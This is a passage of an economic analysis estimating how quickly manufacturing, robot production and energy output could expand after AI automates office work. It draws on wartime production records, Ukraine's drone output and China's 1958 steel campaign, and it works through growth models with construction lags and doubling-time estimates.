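Every production line in a plant can improve while the plant as a whole gets worse. In a made-up example, an aircraft plant cuts the labour in its first model from 100 hours per plane to 40. It then switches to a larger model, worth two of the first, and cuts the labour in that one from 240 hours to 100. Labour per plane has fallen by about 60% on each model, but the plant now uses the equivalent of 50 hours per old plane, compared with 40 before the switch.

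The example also shows why the wartime figures are uncertain. If the new plane is worth three of the old ones, labour for the equivalent of one old plane falls to 33 hours and the plant has improved. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the B-24, and as Field notes, nobody can say with confidence how much of the difference was quality and how much was inflation. Field therefore relies most on comparing 1941 with 1948, when factories were again making mostly civilian goods.

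That comparison depends on how leftover war plants are counted. Field finds that capital grew 6.75% a year over the period, which lowers productivity growth by about 2 percentage points a year, from 0.6% to -1.4%. Some of the new capital was of little use in peacetime, so counting it makes factories look less efficient than they were. But leaving out all government-owned capital would still give a fall of about 0.5% a year, far below the growth of the 1930s.

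The two studies are compatible because Ilzetzki compares planes of the same model from the same plant, which leaves out most of the productivity lost in changing models. Field's totals include that loss. In a robot industry, output per worker should rise quickly once a design settles, but a company that redesigns its robot every year would lose part of the gain each time. AI might carry over more of the lessons from one design to the next than wartime engineers could, though new designs would still need new tooling.

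### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has quickly expanded production of first-person-view drones without much heavy machinery. These are small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera, and most carry explosives. Officials' figures put output at several thousand drones in 2022, several hundred thousand in 2023 and about 2 million in 2024. Much of the early production came from small workshops, and volunteers assembled some drones at home after a short online course.

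The work suits newcomers because this kind of drone has few parts and tolerates small assembly errors. An assembler bolts motors to a carbon-fibre frame, solders them to a circuit board, attaches a camera and a battery, and loads the software. If that takes four hours, 2 million drones a year would need only about 4,000 full-time assemblers. A mistake also costs less on a drone worth a few hundred dollars than on a $30,000 robot, which a badly fitted gearbox could ruin.

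The machines that made the parts were mostly in China, where factories already produced motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards for hobbyists and other industries. When China tightened its export controls, Ukrainian makers faced delays and higher prices and began making more of the parts themselves. Ukraine's growth therefore came partly from putting existing foreign capacity to a new use. Denain and Rivière estimate that growth in world production of these drones rose from 11% a year to 32%, a much smaller change than you would infer from the Ukrainian figures.

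A country with many former office workers could copy this approach for simple robots, wire harnesses and battery packs. It would not work for precision reducers, because other industries have no large stock of them for robot makers to buy.

### China's steel campaign of 1958

China's steel campaign is an extreme case of adding labour without equipment. In 1958 the government set out to double steel production from the previous year's 5.35 million tonnes. It could not build enough modern mills in time, so it told villages, schools and offices to build small furnaces of brick and clay. Up to 90 million people took part at the peak that autumn. They dug ore, cut down trees for fuel and melted cooking pots and farm tools.

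Official figures put the year's steel output at about 11 million tonnes, of which only about 8 million were usable. The village furnaces could not control temperature and impurities well enough to make steel, and mostly produced brittle iron. Usable output still rose by about half, but nearly all of it came from conventional mills, some of them new. The tens of millions of people at small furnaces added almost no usable steel, and they used up coal, transport and scrap that the mills could have used to make more.

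The campaign reduced the agricultural workforce by about 38 million people in a year, or roughly a fifth, and part of the 1958 harvest rotted in the fields. Grain output fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and less than 145 million in 1960. The economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang later attributed about a third of the collapse to the diversion of labour and other resources from farming. They also blamed the government for taking too much grain from the villages. Most estimates of deaths in the famine range from 15 million to 45 million.

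Moving former office workers into factories would leave much less work undone, because AI would be doing their old jobs. Essential work could still go undone if high factory wages also drew people out of farming, nursing or power-line repair before robots could take over. The campaign also shows the risk of targets that measure only quantity. Local officials reported tonnes of metal whether or not anyone could use it, and a robot programme that counted only units could fill warehouses with machines that break down in a week.

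### How much sudden demand speeds up growth

Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew before and after several sudden increases in demand. A growth factor of 1.25 means output rises 25% a year. The last column shows the later factor divided by the earlier one.

| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
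| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, worldwide, since 2022 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, since 2022 | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases and use it in their forecasts of robot output. Rubber and drones fall outside that range. The rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with large government funding.

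Three years of faster growth at a ratio in this range would raise output to between 2.7 and 11 times what it would otherwise have been. But the past surges were in single products, and most of them came from moving workers, metal and machine tools out of other industries. Total US industrial output grew by a factor of only 1.22 a year from 1939 to 1943. The range is therefore useful for forecasting robot output but far too high for capital goods as a whole.

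Denain and Rivière think robot production could grow faster or slower than these cases suggest. Robots that could do most manual work would be worth more than any product in the table, so companies would spend more to remove each shortage. But in the wartime cases, governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

### What would be different for robots

Wartime factories fell far short of running around the clock, even though the government demanded it. Ilzetzki compared aircraft plants' hours with those of a full crew working all 168 hours of the week. The median plant peaked at 52% of that level at the end of 1942, equivalent to about 87 hours a week, up from a peacetime norm of about 60. It then cut its hours as new floor space and better methods reduced the need for night work. If American manufacturing now averages 55 hours a week, the lowest estimate, reaching 87 would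 raise output about 1.6-fold. The wartime record gives little reason to expect most plants to reach the lathe workshop's 144 hours.

AI guidance and computer-controlled machine tools could ease the shortage of skilled workers that held back wartime night shifts.

The machines have become harder to make, though. The Bullard Company told the Senate committee that its Second World War lathe had just over 300 parts, while its 1952 model had about 850. The company made 300 machines a month at its wartime peak and 75 to 80 a month in early 1952. A modern machining centre also needs electronics, precision bearings and position sensors from specialist suppliers, so more industries have to expand before toolmakers can.

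The United States also made nearly all the machine tools it used in 1940 and sold about a fifth of its output to Britain. American robot makers today would depend partly on imported equipment, and no American agency could require a toolmaker in Japan or Germany to fill American orders first.

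## How high output could go, and when new machines lift the limit

Fuller shifts and larger crews could raise manufacturing output by about half, but only once. After that, output can grow only as fast as companies add machines. Some of the new machines would make further machines, so growth would start slowly and then speed up.

### A simple model of the build-up

Binder uses a short calculation to estimate how long this would take. Each year investors take a share *s* of the existing economy's output, *Y*, and use it to build a new industrial sector. The new sector puts everything it makes into its own expansion, which makes its capital, *K*, grow at a yearly rate *g*. Its capital therefore changes by:

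dK/dt = gK + sY

If the new sector starts with nothing, after *t* years it has:

K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output doubles when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes *v* dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, that happens when *K* reaches *vY*, which gives:

t = ln(1 + gv/s)/g

In the United States *v* is about 3. Businesses and households spend about 13% of national output on buildings, equipment and housing, and most of the rest of the economy makes things a new industrial sector couldn't use, so Binder treats 13% as a rough upper limit for *s*. A *g* of 0.6 is close to the maximum growth rate of American industry at its present hours. With these values:

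t = ln(1 + 0.6 × 3/0.13)/0.6 = ln(14.8)/0.6 ≈ 4.5 years

| End of year | New sector's output, as a share of the old economy's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 5 | 138% |
| 6 | 257% |

The new sector takes nearly three years to add a third to total output. Staffing all existing American capital around the clock could add about the same amount much sooner. So for the first three years or so, extra workers on old machines could contribute more than new machines do. The second doubling of total output comes only 21 months after the first.

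The share that investors divert makes surprisingly little difference.

| Share of existing output diverted | Years until total output doubles |
|---|---|
| 26% | 3.4 |
| 13% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 6.0 |
| 1% | 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 |

Halving a small share delays everything by about the time the new sector takes to double, which is 14 months at this growth rate. Cutting the share from 13% to 0.1%, a 130-fold reduction, causes a delay of only eight years. In practice, 13% is too high, because most investment today replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, and the old economy would start to shrink if investors diverted all of it. If two-thirds of the 13% had to go on replacements, about 4% would be left, and output would double in 6.4 years.

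Changing the growth rate has a larger effect. At a diverted share of 13%, lowering *g* from 0.6 to 0.3 lengthens the doubling time from 4.5 years to 6.9, and raising *g* to 1.2 shortens the doubling time to 2.8 years.

Extra workers can affect both numbers. If fuller staffing raises the output of capital goods by half and all of the increase goes to the new sector, the diverted share rises from 13% to 19.5% and the doubling comes after 3.9 years. If the new sector's plants also run around the clock, each dollar of capital produces about a third more. That raises *g* to about 0.8 and lowers *v* to 2.25, and the doubling comes after 2.9 years. Night shifts in the new plants bring the doubling forward by a year, compared with seven months for the old plants' additional output.

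### Construction lags

The formula assumes that new capital starts work as soon as somebody pays for it. A real factory ties up steel, concrete and machinery for months before it makes anything. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a second equation for the cost of this delay. If an economy would grow at rate *a* with no construction lag, and capital takes *τ* years to come into use, its actual growth rate is the *g* that solves:

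g = a × e^(−gτ)

An economy that would double every three months with no lag doubles every six months if new capital takes six months to come into use. The machines starting work today come from materials produced six months ago, when the economy was half its present size, so they add only half as much in proportion. Making every machine twice as productive would shorten the doubling time only to about four months. The same lag slows a slower-growing economy proportionally less. One that would double every year without the lag takes about 16 months with it.

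The average lag is shorter than the time it takes to put up a building, because builders use materials gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, builders pour the first concrete six months before the factory is ready and install the last machines just before it is, so the average lag is about three months. An American factory that takes two years has an average lag of about one year.

Binder added lags to the transition model, with plants running around the clock. Lags of half a year for structures and about five weeks for equipment average 0.3 to 0.5 years, and they increase the time energy output takes to double from 2.4 years to about four. The next table combines lags with different saving rates. Each entry gives the years until energy output doubles, then the years until it quadruples.

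| Share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% or more | 2.4 / 3.8 | 4.1 / 6.0 | 5.6 / 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 / 4.5 | 4.3 / 6.6 | 5.8 / 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 / 6.6 | 5.3 / 8.5 | 6.7 / over 10 |

Cutting the lag from a year to half a year brings the first doubling forward by about 18 months in most of these cases. Extra workers could help shorten the lag, because second and third construction crews could use the same site and cranes at night. They could not shorten every step, since concrete has to harden and the heat-resistant lining of a furnace has to cure. *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves long waits for turbines and transformers out of its construction lags because they mostly come from queues of orders. More workers at the turbine plants could shorten the queue for turbines.

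### How much people save

Saving more than about 70% of output does not speed up growth any further. At that point builders and machinery makers are already working at their limit, so cutting household spending further does not produce more buildings or machines.

Even 50% is far above what rich countries save today, though most people would not have to cut their consumption. If consumption stays at its present level while output grows, the share saved passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption still for so long. But consumption could not start rising immediately, because several industries already sell their entire surplus to households and would need new equipment before they could supply more.

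Rivalry between countries could keep saving high. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two economies of equal size, each able to grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other half, the first has about twice the second's output after two years. A government worried about its neighbour's arms factories would find that gap hard to ignore. But voters who had lost office jobs and now worked in factories might want some of the gains sooner.

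Lags and consumption together lower the long-run growth rate substantially. With costlier mining, Binder's maximum rate at emergency capacity is 0.70 a year. Lags of a month for equipment and six months for structures reduce it to 0.59. In Binder's illustration of how people might divide output between consuming now and investing for later, they reinvest a little over half, and the economy grows at 0.32 a year, which would double it every 2.2 years.

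### How fast robots could double

Other researchers give shorter doubling times, usually counting robots instead of energy. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double, according to Forethought, while the number of humanoids has recently doubled every six months from almost nothing. Neither figure is much evidence of how fast a large robot industry could expand along with the factories that supply it.

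Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways. In the first, they divide the physical capital in American manufacturing by the value the sector adds each year, and find that the sector would need about two years to produce the value of its own capital. Their two- to fourfold gain from AI brings the estimate to a year or less. Reinvesting output continuously would shorten the two-year figure to about 17 months. The calculation leaves out wear and the capital in power stations and mines, and including them would lengthen the estimate.

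Davidson and Hadshar's second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid could earn back its price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. They then raise this to between one and two years, partly because the $100,000 covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made the robot. The factory's owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years, but an industry that doubles every year has to build a whole new factory for each year's growth. Building in a hurry also costs more. Finally, they halve the estimate, assuming that AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay makes up much of the robot's cost.

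They put less weight on this second method, and one passage of the note gives a more cautious answer of "a few years". For comparison, they point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years while demand was strong.

In the interview with Patel, Shulman reasons similarly but reaches a shorter doubling time. He estimates that a $50,000 robot could do work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year and pay for itself within months. He accepts that doubling all of industry in one year would raise capital costs about tenfold, but he expects mass production, AI engineering and the end of most wages to reduce costs by at least as much. The number of robots would then double in less than a year, and later in months.

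The fall in costs accounts for most of the difference. Suppose the robot does $300,000 of work a year and its whole price is capital cost. A tenfold increase in that cost raises the price from $50,000 to $500,000, which takes 20 months to earn back. A tenfold saving returns the price to $50,000 and the payback time to two months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Change in the cost of making capital |
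|---|---|---|
| Binder, present methods | 10–15 months | None |
| Davidson and Hadshar | About a year | AI makes capital 2–4 times as productive |
| Binder, better use of known methods | 4–8 months | Cheaper plants, but no new technology |
| Shulman | Under a year, then months | Tenfold or greater fall |

The changes in the third row close part of the gap. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder leaves out the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that automated production would not need, and assumes companies can build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor purchase when the economy will be many times larger within ten. Bringing back older, labour-heavy production methods adds further speed. Nearly all of these changes require new plants, so they would do little in the first two years.

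A tenfold saving across all industry would probably take much longer. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve, and the figure is about three for the economy as a whole. A tenfold fall in costs takes a little over three halvings, so production would have to double about ten times, a thousandfold increase. Humanoid makers can manage that, going from 16,000 robots a year to 16 million, but construction firms and makers of power stations cannot. Robots are such a small part of a fast-growing economy that a tenfold fall in their price alone would barely change how fast the whole system doubles.

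Shulman expects AI engineers to find savings without first making a thousand times as much. That is possible, since the past figures come from human engineers learning at human speed. But it is an assumption about new technology, and the extra workers would not contribute to those savings. Shulman's short first phase also depends on the car industry making a billion robots a year, at least ten times the estimate for early models based on the industry's floor space and sales.

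A doubling time of about a year therefore looks reasonable for a mature system of robots, factories and power supply. It could fall to four to eight months once companies have rebuilt their plants. Either way, the first doubling would take several years because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries.

### When people would run short again

A shortage of machines limits output at first, but as the number of machines grows, they need more people to run them. If robots arrived late, labour would eventually become the scarce input again.

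Most of the work would be in six industries. The table shows the number of Americans working in each in the mid-2020s, multiplied by the increase in its share of output on Binder's fastest path. This is the workforce that a new sector as large as today's whole economy would need at current staffing levels.

| Industry | Workers now | Increase in share of output | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
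| Construction | 8.3 million | 4.1× | 34 million |
| Machinery | 1.1 million | 16× | 18 million |
| Fabricated metals | 1.5 million | 6.4× | 10 million |
| Electronics | 1.1 million | 5.8× | 6 million |
| Primary metals | 0.4 million | 11× | 4 million |
| Motor vehicles | 1.0 million | 3.4× | 3 million |
| Total | about 13 million | | about 75 million |

AI would reduce these numbers. By Binder's count of tasks, only about 39% of the work in such industries needs human hands or someone to operate a vehicle or crane. If software and sensors did the rest, the 75 million would fall to about 29 million.

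Suppose 60 million people worked in these industries, a little over a third of Americans now in work. They could staff a new sector about twice the size of today's economy. With the values used earlier (*g* = 0.6, *v* = 3, *s* = 0.13), the new sector would have enough machines to reach that size after 5.6 years, when total output would be three times its present level. With 40 million people, labour would run short after five years. If AI could not take over any of the workers' tasks, 60 million people would be enough for a little over four years.

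These dates are close together because the machine stock is growing so fast by then that it soon absorbs even a large addition to the workforce. By about the fourth year of Binder's transition model, robots do the work of 80 million people. If robots arrived close to that schedule, labour would probably not limit output again. If they came three or four years late, it would, and construction would run short of workers first because it accounts for nearly half of the jobs.

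Binder uses the same reasoning to argue that output could grow 20-fold before it needed more people, even if people still had to do one task in 20. In the simple model, that growth takes a little over nine years, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

Economic history gives some reason for doubt. Jones and Tonetti study weak links, the tasks that hold back production when machines improve at everything else. They calculate that if American companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they used for the old ones, 87% of productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have disappeared. Growth has come mainly from giving machines new tasks. This fits Binder's arithmetic, in which output stops at 20 times its present level if the last task stays with people, however good the machines become. The argument therefore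 depends more than Binder's wording suggests on the expectation that the last tasks will eventually be automated.

The 20-fold figure also requires that anyone can do the remaining work. If one task in 20 were setting up precision grinders, and only one worker in a thousand could do it, output would stall far below 20 times its present level, unless AI coaching could supply the skill.

### Ceilings after one, three and five years

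The published estimates answer parts of the question. Denain and Rivière forecast robot production, while Binder models the whole American economy.

| Published estimate | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids made per year, worldwide (Denain and Rivière) | 5–10 million after three years | Demand surges at the end of 2027; human managers; output of precision gearboxes grows at least tenfold |
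| Robots in use, United States (Binder) | 20 million after about four years, hundreds of millions after eight | Full automation; plants run around the clock; no construction lag |
| Energy output, United States (Binder) | 2× after 4.3 years, 4× after 6.6 | Full automation; plants run around the clock; half-year lag; half of output saved |

The next table fills in the missing years with calculations based on these estimates. Year zero is when AI can do most desk work and demand for robots jumps. The upper figures are achievable only if nearly everything goes well.

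| Calculated ceiling | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids made per year, worldwide | 0.5–1 million | 5–10 million | 15–50 million |
| Output of capital goods, United States | 1.3–2× | 3–5× | 5–16× |
| Energy output, United States | 1–1.2× | 1.2–1.5× | 1.5–2.8× |

Denain and Rivière's scenario starts with 200,000 humanoid robots a year. They assume that output was doubling every nine months before the surge, which would bring it to 500,000 after a year. New factories would only just be opening by then, so the upper figure of a million is based on how many gearboxes existing plants could supply with fuller shifts. The three-year figure comes directly from Denain and Rivière. Later figures use the doubling times of 10 to 16 months that they infer for established robot types during a surge in demand. The two- to tenfold speed-up that Todd thinks possible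 with advanced AI would put production well above this range, if gearbox makers could keep up.

**Capital goods.** The first-year range is the estimate of what manufacturing as a whole could produce with existing machines by the end of the year, once newcomers have learned their jobs. After that, new machines add to output. The calculation starts from the best guess of 1.5 and applies Binder's growth rates of 0.32 to 0.59 a year, with and without a realistic amount of consumption. These rates assume that plants keep running around the clock and have the people or robots to staff them. American machine-tool output grew about 6.5-fold in three years during the Second World War, but that was one small industry drawing on all the others. A three- to fivefold increase in all capital goods, including construction, would be a greater achievement.

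At the top of the three-year range, output rises fivefold. Fully staffing existing machines multiplies output by 1.5, and new capital multiplies it by a further factor of about 3.3. At the bottom of the range, new capital still multiplies output by 1.9.

**Energy.** Few new power stations would open in the first year, so nearly all of the increase would come from running existing ones harder at night. The figures for later years use Binder's doubling times of 4.1 to 6.7 years, which cover lags of half a year to a year and saving rates of 30% or more. They also assume that growth speeds up as it does in the simple model. American builders would have to work faster than they do now to reach the upper figures.

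The choice of fuel matters more in the fifth year than in the first. Binder's maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year at emergency capacity relies largely on fossil fuels, and quadrupling the economy's capital would use up most of the remaining oil. At costs projected for 2030, an economy running entirely on nuclear power could grow at 0.50 a year, and one running on solar panels and batteries at 0.45. The solar economy would double in about a year and a half, compared with under 11 months at the maximum rate.

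Energy could also limit the output of capital goods. If the industries that make them use about a tenth of the country's electricity, making four times as much would raise total demand by 30%, which the three-year range for energy just about covers. Making sixteen times as much would raise it by 150%, so capital goods output could reach its highest figure only if energy supply nearly reached its own.
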